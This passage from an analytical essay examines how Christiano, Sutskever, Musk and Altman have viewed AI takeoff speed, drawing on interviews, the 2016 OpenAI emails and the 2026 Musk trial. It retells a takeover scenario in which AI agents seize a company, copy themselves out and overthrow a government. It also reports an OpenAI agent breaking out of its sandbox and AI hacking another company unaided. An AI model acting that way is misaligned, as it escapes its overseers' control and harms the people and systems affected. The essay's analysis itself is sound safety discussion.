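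According to Patel, Christiano therefore wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. This isn't a call to stop all AI development. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström describes it more narrowly, as a pause on "certain kinds of algorithmic progress". It makes sense to target algorithms because better ones could drive a software explosion on existing chips, and because they are much easier to steal than a data centre.

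In 2021, Christiano said that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and later changed their minds all at once. A pause might create a milder version of this problem if companies kept adding chips during it. The pause would have to improve security and control enough to make up for that risk.

Short summaries have made his forecast sound more definite than it was. The interview is titled "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano predicts "very rapid progress very soon", with a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months. Both are fair as warnings, but Christiano gave superintelligence only a one-in-three chance of arriving within the year, even if nobody slowed down.

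### A conversion or a shorter timeline?

The rate of economic growth is the best reason to think events are moving away from Christiano's original picture. World output is still growing by roughly 3% a year. In the United States, where much of the leading AI work is done, the government estimated annualized growth of 4.3% for the third quarter of 2026. Four years at these rates would raise output by about 13% and 18% respectively, while his slow takeoff requires output to double in that time.

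If Christiano's one-in-three scenario comes true, little time is left for world output to complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Suppose superintelligence arrives in late 2027 and output first doubles within a single year in 2029. If output grows by 3% a year from 2025 to 2027, it would have to grow by 83% in 2028 to complete the four-year doubling first, so the takeoff would almost certainly count as fast.

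He hasn't failed the test yet, because output hasn't doubled in one year either, and a four-year doubling could still come first if the economy responded slowly to superintelligence. But this would be an odd success for his theory, because he had expected the economic boom to come before superintelligence and serve as a warning, not to follow it.

In 2021, Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe. That easier test has also not been met. A few months later, in the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he suggested a bet that Yudkowsky would win if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Yudkowsky would also win if it became clear that AI-driven AI research would lead to a singularity before there was time for rapid growth. Superintelligence by late 2027 would probably meet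 the second condition, so Christiano now thinks there is a substantial chance that he would lose.

His account of how a takeover might happen also resembles Yudkowsky's 2008 example of an AI that breaks into computers across the internet. As Häggström retells it, a group of AI agents inside a company takes control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the government.

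Other evidence suggests that Christiano has changed his mind much more about dates than about takeoff. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is "remarkably close" to one he might have described in 2016. Häggström also treats the interview mainly as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner.

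Christiano's forecasts support this reading. In early 2022, he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. By late 2026, he had a much shorter timeline, giving superintelligence, a more demanding standard, about a 33% chance of arriving within a year. His earlier 30% for a fast takeoff isn't comparable to that 33%, because it concerned the order of two economic doublings and had no date attached.

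In 2021, Christiano already thought the last stage of AI progress could be very fast. He imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research as a whole, then perhaps doubling it again after six months, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 12 months. So a year from a large speed-up in research to superintelligence is roughly what he described five years earlier. Progress towards that point has also been fairly continuous, with coding assistants improving from nearly useless to very useful over several years.

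In the interview, Christiano said that a very fast transition would go badly in many ways and that people would probably need to slow it down. He was making this point when he said there was "very little chance" of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". Out of context, that remark could sound as if he had abandoned his view that progress would be gradual.

The change in his timeline does weaken his case for a gradual takeoff, though. Weaker AI can transform the economy before superintelligence only if companies have time to deploy it. Christiano recognised this in 2021, when he said that if truly drastic change came as early as 2025, some of his important assumptions would have failed and he wouldn't much trust his prediction. The same reasoning applies to 2027. He was right that AI would improve in visible steps and attract huge investment, but probably wrong about how much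 those steps would change the economy before much stronger AI became possible.

Christiano now gives a large chance to a takeoff so fast that many people would call it hard, but this falls short of a conversion. He reached that view by expecting continuous progress to accelerate, and he hasn't adopted Yudkowsky's idea of a hidden threshold or a strange prototype. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, calls "fast" and "slow" takeoff unclear concepts and uses Christiano's output test as an example.

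Christiano is also still less certain of disaster than Yudkowsky. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano gives a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, well below the chance of extinction that MIRI's leaders give.

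## What do Ilya Sutskever's and Elon Musk's words show?

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff at length and in public, but there is much less evidence of Ilya Sutskever's and Elon Musk's views. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, discussed a "hard takeoff" in a two-paragraph email to his colleagues in January 2016. Musk, who then co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, replied "Yup". Journalists and lawyers have quoted the exchange many times, often without the part about takeoff.

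### The emails of 2 January 2016

On 2 January, Musk received an email criticising the interviews in which he and others had praised open-source AI, which anyone can download and use. OpenAI had launched three weeks earlier as a non-profit with the aim of spreading the benefits of AI as widely as possible. The sender wrote that openness was no "panacea" for safety and that OpenAI's approach might "increase the risk to the world". The sender also linked to an essay that made some of the arguments, and asked Musk to reply to them.

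Musk forwarded it six minutes later to Sutskever, Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman. Sutskever answered after 48 minutes, and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes after that. These times come from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection posted on LessWrong that doesn't show the first sender's name. Documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later identified the sender as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. His name appears in the court copy reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) and in the exhibit list in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

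### Why openness depends on takeoff

The essay was *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), by Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten). It responded to an interview in which Musk and Altman said that many AIs would probably be safer than one. The interviewer had asked whether OpenAI would help "Dr. Evil", who wants to use AI to do harm. Alexander was more worried about "Dr. Amoral", who wants to finish first and doesn't check whether the AI is safe.

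Dr. Amoral's rival, "Dr. Good", tests an AI until confident in it. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, perhaps because the best researchers understand the danger and join Dr. Good. If Dr. Good publishes everything, the head start disappears, because Dr. Amoral can download the designs and run them while Dr. Good is still testing.

How much this matters depends on the speed of takeoff. If AI improves slowly, many groups will have AIs of similar ability and time to adjust them. The main danger is then that one company controls the only good AI, and openness helps to prevent this. In a hard takeoff, there is hardly any time between the first useful AI and one that nobody controls. Alexander imagined an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. In that case, giving everyone a copy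 of the January AI would not protect anyone.

His argument also depends on how hard AI is to control. He pointed out that Google Maps still occasionally suggests driving off a cliff, even though tens of millions of people have tested it. Google can fix such errors, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist being fixed. If AI became superhuman quickly, tests on the earlier version would also be of little use in predicting how the later one would behave.

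| | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual takeoff** | Openness helps, because nobody can monopolise AI | Openness helps careless developers, but others may have time to respond |
| **Hard takeoff** | Openness gives enormous power to people with bad aims | Openness lets the most careless developer start the takeoff |

Alexander says little about a gradual takeoff with AI that is hard to control, so that entry is an extension of his reasoning.

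Alexander's evidence for a possible hard takeoff is similar to Yudkowsky's. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but humans got from spears to nuclear weapons in only tens of thousands. He suspected that once researchers had the basic principles, they could reach human level and then superintelligence mostly by simulating more neurons. Developers have since made neural networks far larger, and this has worked very well. But the gains have come in visible steps over several years, at rapidly rising cost. This counts against his month-long example more than against his advice, which depends only on a real chance of a hard takeoff.

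The essay is weaker on the dangers of secrecy. Alexander thought a government would break up or regulate any company whose AI made it too powerful, unless the AI improved too quickly for the government to react. He overlooked gradual disempowerment, which would give governments no sudden event to react to.

### What the email commits Sutskever to

Sutskever's reply begins "The article is concerned with a hard takeoff scenario", and the rest of the paragraph summarises that concern. If a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI, which would take off. Sutskever doesn't say how likely he thinks either condition is. His summary also isn't quite accurate, because Alexander worried mainly about careless people, who needn't be unscrupulous.

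In the second paragraph, Sutskever gives his own opinion that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI gets closer to building AI. He says the "Open" in its name means that everyone should benefit from AI, and that OpenAI doesn't have to share the science. For now, though, he thinks sharing everything is "definitely the right strategy", because it helps with recruitment.

This advice makes sense even for someone who considers a hard takeoff unlikely. Suppose the chance of one is 5%, and publishing the final designs would cause a catastrophe if it happened. Keeping the designs secret would still be sensible unless publishing them had enormous benefits. The email therefore can't show whether Sutskever put the chance of a hard takeoff at 5% or 95%.

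His plan also fits poorly with the most extreme kind of hard takeoff, because it depends on OpenAI noticing when AI was getting close and having time to change its policy. In Alexander's example, OpenAI would have had less than a month.

Some evidence suggests that this reasoning affected OpenAI's policy. In March 2016, Brockman drafted answers for a Wired fact-checker, which appear in the same email archive. He wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk replied, "Sounds good". But the founders had considered withholding dangerous work before Alexander wrote his essay. In June 2015, Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source. That November, he proposed requiring board approval to release anything that might compromise humanity's safety. So the hard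 takeoff scenario probably strengthened an existing plan.

Brockman's draft also kept the more optimistic argument that many AIs of about equal ability could keep a bad actor in check. That argument works best in a gradual takeoff. OpenAI's founders seem to have been preparing for both a hard and a gradual takeoff.

Competition gave them another reason to share less. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google, open research might help Google "for free". That concern would apply at any speed of takeoff.

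### Signs that he took the scenario seriously

There is also reason to read more into the email. Hassabis had asked for counter-arguments, so Sutskever had an obvious chance to call a hard takeoff far-fetched. Instead, he accepted the scenario as a basis for policy.

Some of his later emails, which OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with Musk, support this reading. In July 2017, he told Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". Reaching AGI would also require the right algorithm, which he expected researchers to find within another two to four years. He wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and thought that with enough money it could set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Two months later, he and Brockman told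 Musk that OpenAI's goal included avoiding "an AGI dictatorship".

These emails describe AGI as something that might arrive suddenly and give great power to whoever had it first, which is close to the hard takeoff view on suddenness and locality. But takeoff begins when AGI arrives, and Sutskever didn't say how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. He came closer in June 2017, when he wrote that AIs competing against one another would have to become more intelligent "without bound". Such competition could take AI past human level, but he didn't say how quickly.

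Other emails make a single decisive breakthrough sound less likely. In February 2016, Musk wrote that he was surprised researchers were taking so long to work out how AI could learn concepts. Sutskever replied that solving this would not be enough, because AI also needed to get better at learning without labelled examples, applying old knowledge to new tasks, learning throughout its lifetime and using language. He added, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". In July 2017 he still thought several were missing. Some of his forecasts from that time were too optimistic. For example, he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years.

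Together, the emails make it reasonable to think that Sutskever considered a hard takeoff a serious possibility in 2016 and 2017, but they don't show that he thought it more likely than a gradual one.

### How the takeoff sentence disappeared

By March 2024, Musk was suing OpenAI, which he accused of becoming a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. OpenAI (2024) responded publicly, arguing that Musk had always understood that its mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. It quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's "Yup" as evidence.

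The quotation began with the sentence about becoming less open, so it left out the hard takeoff scenario that prompted the advice. It also stopped before Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was right for the time being. These omissions made the email more useful to OpenAI, because Sutskever appeared to be stating a general principle when he was replying to a particular worry about safety.

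Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) and VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* began quoting the email at the same point and treated it as a statement about open source, though VentureBeat kept the remark about recruitment. The Verge's later exhibit list mentions Hassabis's objection and the link to Alexander's essay, but its summary of Sutskever's answer also omits takeoff.

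Another shortened version of the quotation produced the opposite distortion. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) posted the takeoff sentence on his blog the day after OpenAI's statement, but he began the quotation at "If a hard takeoff occurs". Without the preceding words about the article, the worry looks like Sutskever's own. Even this version is conditional, so reading it as a forecast would also be a mistake.

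A later version of Musk's case went to trial in California in April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that his lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity whose mission was "the safe, open development of artificial intelligence". The email helped OpenAI answer this charge because it showed Musk agreeing to less openness. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, brought it up while cross-examining Musk, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. When Savitt also asked whether Musk's own AI company, xAI, had open-sourced the advanced versions of its Grok model, Musk said, "No, but it will."

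The trial did not examine the idea of a hard takeoff. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, as quoted in Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) shows that the jury answered only questions about the deadline, so the verdict did not settle what the founders had promised about openness. Musk said he would appeal.

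### Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence

After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence. It would do its research in seclusion and sell nothing until it had a safe and mature system. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he was less firm about this plan. The Decoder reported that he accepted that a gradual release might be necessary to show society how powerful AI is and so encourage regulation.

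This isn't a prediction of gradual takeoff, because a company's release schedule mainly affects how much warning outsiders get and doesn't determine how quickly its AI improves.

The remark shows a change of emphasis. In 2016, Sutskever thought OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but by 2025 he saw a safety reason for showing people more. The two positions are compatible, because a company can let people use an AI without publishing how it works.

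He also said in the interview that AI was entering a new period. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) gives his rough dates: an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026. If progress again depends more on new ideas than on larger models, past trends are a worse guide. Both a long delay and a sudden jump become easier to imagine, so his account doesn't favour either kind of takeoff.

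Short quotations from Sutskever can sound more relevant to takeoff than they are. *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) features his statement that AI will one day "do all the things that we can do". The headline calls this a prediction about superintelligence, but the sentence only describes AI reaching human level. In it, Sutskever doesn't say when this will happen or how fast AI will improve afterwards.

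SSI may release a product before it builds superintelligence. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that SSI had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and might have been about to unveil its first product.

### What Musk was agreeing to

Musk's "Yup" is even weaker evidence than Sutskever's email, because Musk may have been agreeing only with the advice to become less open.

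Musk's other emails from those years are mostly about who would control AI. In February 2016, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought its chance of building what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. By December 2018 he believed that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". He feared that one project would get far ahead of everyone else, which is the locality part of the hard takeoff view. But a rich company could also build such a lead over many years.

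Musk's plan for OpenAI also suggests that he wasn't confident of a hard takeoff. He wanted AI's power to be "widely distributed", which Alexander argues helps only if takeoff is slow enough for many people to have useful AIs at the same time. The plan puzzled Alexander, because Musk had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and was now helping to give it away.

Musk has continued to warn about AI while building it. In 2023, shortly before he incorporated xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing giant AI models. At the 2026 OpenAI trial, he was still keen to tell the jury that AI might kill everyone (SFist, *In OpenAI trial, Elon Musk really wants jury to know*, 2026). His warnings about AI's danger don't show that he expects a hard takeoff, since a slow one could be just as deadly.

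A social media post from March 2026, which became an exhibit in the trial, is more informative about locality. Musk wrote that Tesla would be "one of the companies to make AGI" and probably the first to give it a humanoid body. He therefore expected several companies to reach AGI, and no longer described a race that DeepMind was bound to win. He didn't say in the post what would happen after that, and one of those companies could still pull far ahead of the others.

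## What takeoff does Sam Altman expect?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also received the 2016 emails, but he has said far more about takeoff in public than Sutskever or Musk. Many of his remarks are about which kind of takeoff would be safest, and readers can easily mistake them for predictions.

### "All of a sudden go vertical"

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman published two blog posts about what he called superhuman machine intelligence. He thought it was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and probably decades away. Some of his reasoning resembled Yudkowsky's. He pointed out that human brains look much like chimpanzee brains but can do vastly more, and he thought researchers might be only one algorithm away from matching human brains.

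Altman also argued that machine intelligence grows as a "double exponential", because programs and computers improve exponentially and self-improving software would too. That isn't quite right, because if two things each double every year, their product quadruples every year, which is faster but still an ordinary exponential. Progress becomes explosive only if the doubling time gets shorter.

Altman's conclusion was more cautious than his argument. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", but added in brackets that it might be so gradual that people would barely notice. In the posts, he gave no durations and didn't say how likely either possibility was.

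On locality, Altman wrote that what happened with the first superhuman system would be very important. He wanted its makers to ensure that it could detect rival systems but would not act against them, a rule that matters most if the first system has a large lead. By December 2015, when he was launching OpenAI, he put more weight on a world with many AIs. In the interview that Slate Star Codex criticised, he said it was "far more likely" that many AIs would hold bad actors in check than that one AI would be a billion times more powerful than anything else. That prediction was also the rationale for OpenAI, so it may have been partly a hope.

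### Short timelines and a slow takeoff

Altman set out his best-known position in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He wrote that AGI could come soon or far in the future, and that the takeoff from the first AGI to more powerful successors could be slow or fast. He said many people at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was a short timeline with a slow takeoff.

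This is a judgement about which takeoff would be safest, though readers often treat it as a forecast of a slow one. Altman's forecast, in the same post, leans towards a fast takeoff. He wrote that AGI able to speed up its own development might cause major changes "surprisingly quickly", and that even if the transition started slowly, OpenAI expected it to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages".

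Altman came closer to forecasting a slow takeoff a month later, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He placed himself in the quadrant with short timelines and slow takeoffs, and said that fast takeoffs scared him. But he may have been stating a preference rather than a forecast, since his company had just called that quadrant the safest.

### Why releasing AI early might slow takeoff

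Altman's theory of how to get the slow takeoff he preferred relied on the hardware overhang, or unused computing power. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year, and the first AGI arrives when there is enough to run a million AI researchers. The AI workforce can then grow only as fast as people build more chips. Now suppose researchers instead stop work for ten years while chip production continues, and then finish the same AGI. Computing power has doubled ten times, so the AGI can start with about a billion AI researchers on its first day. An earlier AGI therefore has less unused hardware to expand into.

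OpenAI's policy of releasing each model extended this reasoning to other kinds of unused potential. When customers already use almost the best AI that exists, the next model is a small step for everyone, because businesses have adapted to the current one and regulators have seen what it does wrong. A laboratory that keeps its models secret for five years makes the public absorb five years of progress at once. OpenAI wanted to learn from weaker systems so that people would less often have only "one shot to get it right", a problem that MIRI calls the first critical try.

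The argument about secrecy is stronger than the argument about chips. The example above depends on everybody stopping research. If AGI takes ten more years because it is difficult, and researchers keep working, weaker AIs will already be using most of the new chips. An early AGI might also leave a different kind of overhang, because companies that haven't yet spent all they could on computing can multiply their spending as soon as they see what the money would buy.

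Early release can even add to the overhang, because a popular product needs huge data centres that a laboratory can later switch to AI research. Altman has also tried to raise money to make more AI chips. That is hard to reconcile with a worry about too much hardware, unless the extra chips are used at once.

The more common objection is that early release speeds up the race. A successful product shows rivals what is possible, attracts investors and gives every company a reason to hurry. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released three months before Altman's post, did all of this. Altman also assumed that laboratories would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon, perhaps because fewer of them would be involved, but a race brings in more competitors and makes each more reluctant to wait.

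To compare the two effects, suppose, for illustration, that early release brings AGI forward from 2035 to 2030 but makes the takeoff last three years instead of one. People lose five years of preparation before takeoff and gain two during it. Early release is then better only if a year of working with roughly human-level AI is worth more than two and a half years of working with weaker systems. It might be, because safety researchers could study the dangerous systems directly and get help from them. Buck Shlegeris's reply to MIRI is close to this argument. But the benefit disappears if the race also makes companies rush through the extra years.

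OpenAI acknowledged the problem, writing that the balance could shift if releases were "accelerating an unsafe race", in which case it would significantly change its plans. It also expected that AGI projects would need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Astral Codex Ten, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared such promises to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted as soon as climate change became a real threat. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI thought releasing models in the meantime would improve safety, but a company that profits from going ahead is badly placed to judge when to slow down.

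### "The takeoff has started"

Early in 2025, Altman said a fast takeoff looked more possible to him than it had before. The most likely source is *Sam Altman on the future of AI and humanity* (2025), a conversation with the psychologist Adam Grant on the podcast ReThinking, released on 7 January. The remark is evidence that his estimate rose, but it would fit a rise from 5% to 15% as well as one from 40% to 70%.

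Altman didn't expect everyday life to collapse. Dyos (2025), in *Sam Altman says the kid he’s expecting soon will never be smarter*, reports from the same conversation that Altman thought his child would never be smarter than AI. He said people would still value human ability, but not for "raw, intellectual horsepower".

*The Gentle Singularity*, the essay Altman published that June, also combines huge technical change with fairly ordinary life. In it he wrote that "the takeoff has started". Although the line could pass for Yudkowsky's out of context, Altman's evidence was undramatic: scientists said that AI had made them two or three times more productive, and AI was helping people build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code with no human involved. He was applying "takeoff" to an earlier stage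 than most writers on the subject, who say it begins at human-level AI.

Altman's remarks about speed are conditional. He wrote that if AI could do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", the rate of progress would obviously be very different. The first would be ten times the old pace and the second 120 times, and he didn't say which he expected.

The essay's predictions about daily life are much calmer. Altman thought living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable", and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical to anyone facing forward and flat to anyone looking back. An exponential curve looks this way however fast it grows, because each doubling adds as much as all the progress before it. Its smoothness therefore doesn't show that people could keep up.

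Some of his examples would count as a fast takeoff on Cotra's measure, which counts years of technological progress per calendar year. He suggested that people might finish high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. Altman's singularity is therefore gentle mainly because he is confident that people adapt to almost anything, not because he expects technology to advance slowly. On locality, he again stated a preference, saying that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

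OpenAI's official statements from this period also stressed continuity. The Decoder reported that the company no longer expected AGI to arrive in one breakthrough and now saw it as a series of steady improvements. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) noted as a precedent that AI had passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine must converse like a person, and daily life "just kept going". This is good evidence that people can adapt to a chatbot that talks well, but weaker evidence about AI that does research, because such AI would change the pace of further advances.

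### A faster takeoff than he had thought

Altman's clearest forecast came in early 2026, at an event in India called Express Adda. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, he said he expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought" and found this stressful. He based the forecast on how much OpenAI's internal models were speeding up its own research. He thought AGI was "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off". Unlike the passage about a decade of research in a month, this forecast is unconditional. But Altman didn't say how long he expected takeoff to last, or how long he had originally expected.

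In April, Altman (2026) wrote *Our principles*, a statement of OpenAI's principles. TechRadar found it much softer than the 2025 essay and joked that the AGI rocket was "still on the landing pad". Its tone is a poor guide to the takeoff he expects, because a statement of principles is mostly about how a company means to behave. Altman was concerned with who would hold power. As TechRadar quotes him, either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power "in a decentralized way". He treated both as possible, so he sounded less sure than he had in 2015 that there would be many AIs in balance.

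His use of the word "singularity" is even less reliable as a guide to timing. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. In July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", as Fortune (2026) reported. ABC13's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) notes that he said this days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own, and that he still thought the singularity would be "awesome for the world". By December he was saying that people were on the "eve" of it, which, taken literally, contradicts his July statement.

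### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

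According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposed limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

Altman and Brockman think alignment alone would not be enough. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Their worry is about the gap between people and machines, and it would apply even if that gap took twenty years to open.

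To measure the gap, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each step the model gives a probability to the word fragment that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

If a model gives the right fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product of their inverses is 256 and its fourth root is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better.

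Perplexity has advantages for this purpose because it is a single number that every laboratory already knows how to calculate, and it changes smoothly as models improve. But laboratories would have to use the same text and adjust for different ways of splitting it into fragments. The scale also doesn't show which score corresponds to human level, let alone "too far above human", so somebody would have to work out which scores correspond to dangerous abilities.

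A limit on perplexity would also apply to one model at a time, and ten thousand copies of a model have the same perplexity as one. In the interview he gave a week later, Altman described large "swarms" of AI agents working on one problem as a new dimension of scaling, according to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation. If groups of AIs can achieve what no member could, which Genewein and colleagues list as a route to superintelligence, a laboratory could respect the limit and still build AI far more capable than people.

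Constantin points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. In a commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is accurate in the sense that the proposal wouldn't force anyone to do anything. But OpenAI presented it as a starting point, and Altman later said that talks with other laboratories had begun.

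OpenAI's actions give the proposal some support. In September, one of its agents broke out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. OpenAI said this had a "real competitive cost" and argued that without shared rules, cautious laboratories would fall behind. Critics of early release had warned about this race between laboratories, and by 2026 OpenAI was giving it as the reason one company couldn't slow down by itself.

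### The "eve of the singularity"

Altman went further in an interview on The a16z Show, released on 6 December. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as agreeing with "the SF crowd", meaning people in San Francisco's AI world, that "we are on the eve of the singularity". He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said he regretted having to support a cap.

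His most important remark was about recursive self-improvement (RSI). Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as saying his confidence that "we push the button on full RSI and nothing goes wrong" was "not super-high". He therefore wanted shared limits on "how fast and how far" it could go. The limit on speed went beyond the November proposal, which was about how far AI should get. He thought such limits mattered more than requiring laboratories to release each model to the public before using it for automated research. In 2023, early release had been his main way of making the transition gradual.

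Altman spoke of a button, as if full self-improvement were a decision that laboratories could foresee and agree to postpone. In a classic hard takeoff, by contrast, AI improves suddenly and runs out of control. If AI takes over research one task at a time, there may be no single decision to postpone, and each step will seem as harmless as the one before it.

Altman also said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029 and didn't know how much slow physical experiments would hold back progress in biology. He suggested that GDP might fall while people's lives got much better, because AI would make things so cheap. If he is right about that, Christiano's output test could miss the takeoff.

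### Did Altman change his mind?

The table puts the same four questions to his main statements.

| Statement | How fast? | How sudden? | How local? | Forecast or conditional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 blog posts | Possibly "very quickly" | Vertical or barely noticeable | The first system matters greatly | Two possibilities |
| *Planning for AGI and beyond*, 2023 | Slow or fast, but quick at the end | AGI is one point on a continuum | Several projects that should coordinate | A preference and a short forecast |
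| Early 2025 remark | Fast takeoff more possible than before | Unclear | Unclear | A change in probability |
| *The Gentle Singularity*, 2025 | Perhaps a decade of research in a year or a month | One smooth curve | Wants power widely spread | A calm forecast with a dramatic "if" |
| Express Adda, early 2026 | Faster than he first thought | Unclear | Unclear | Forecast |
| a16z interview, December 2026 | Too fast to predict 2029 | On the "eve" of it | Several laboratories need common limits | A forecast about the singularity, a conditional warning about RSI |

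On one reading, Altman was a gradualist who changed his mind. He said at Express Adda that takeoff will be faster than he "originally thought", which implies that he once expected a slower one. His early 2025 remark also supports this reading, as does his willingness to argue for a cap that he says he dislikes.

On the other reading, Altman always allowed for both kinds of takeoff. He mentioned both in a single sentence of his 2015 posts, and in 2023 he expected the final stages to be quick. He also supported limits long before 2026. In 2015 he suggested requiring human intervention before each new iteration of self-improving software, which is stricter than anything he proposed in 2026. In 2023 he wrote that the most advanced projects might have to limit how quickly they increased their computing power.

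The second reading fits the whole record better, but it needs amending because Altman has moved towards expecting a faster takeoff and has said so. His published statements about what would keep a takeoff manageable have changed more. In 2023 he relied mostly on releasing models step by step, and by late 2026 he wanted rules that would stop laboratories from taking the next step too soon. Critics who regard such talk as marketing doubt that he means it.

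These statements don't show that Altman holds the hard takeoff view as Yudkowsky first stated it. He hasn't predicted that one project will leave the rest of the world behind in days or weeks, and his plan for common limits would make little sense if he thought only one laboratory mattered. He has never put a number on the chance of a very fast takeoff, so it's impossible to tell how likely he thinks it is. Every statement in the table is consistent with either a 10% or a 60% estimate.

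## What do Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis expect?

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, two of OpenAI's main rivals. Amodei has set out his expectations in several long essays. Hassabis has mostly given short answers in interviews, so his position is less clear. Both think AI could improve much faster than the world can change, so whether they expect a fast takeoff depends partly on whether the term refers to the AI itself or to its effects.

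### A century of biology in ten years

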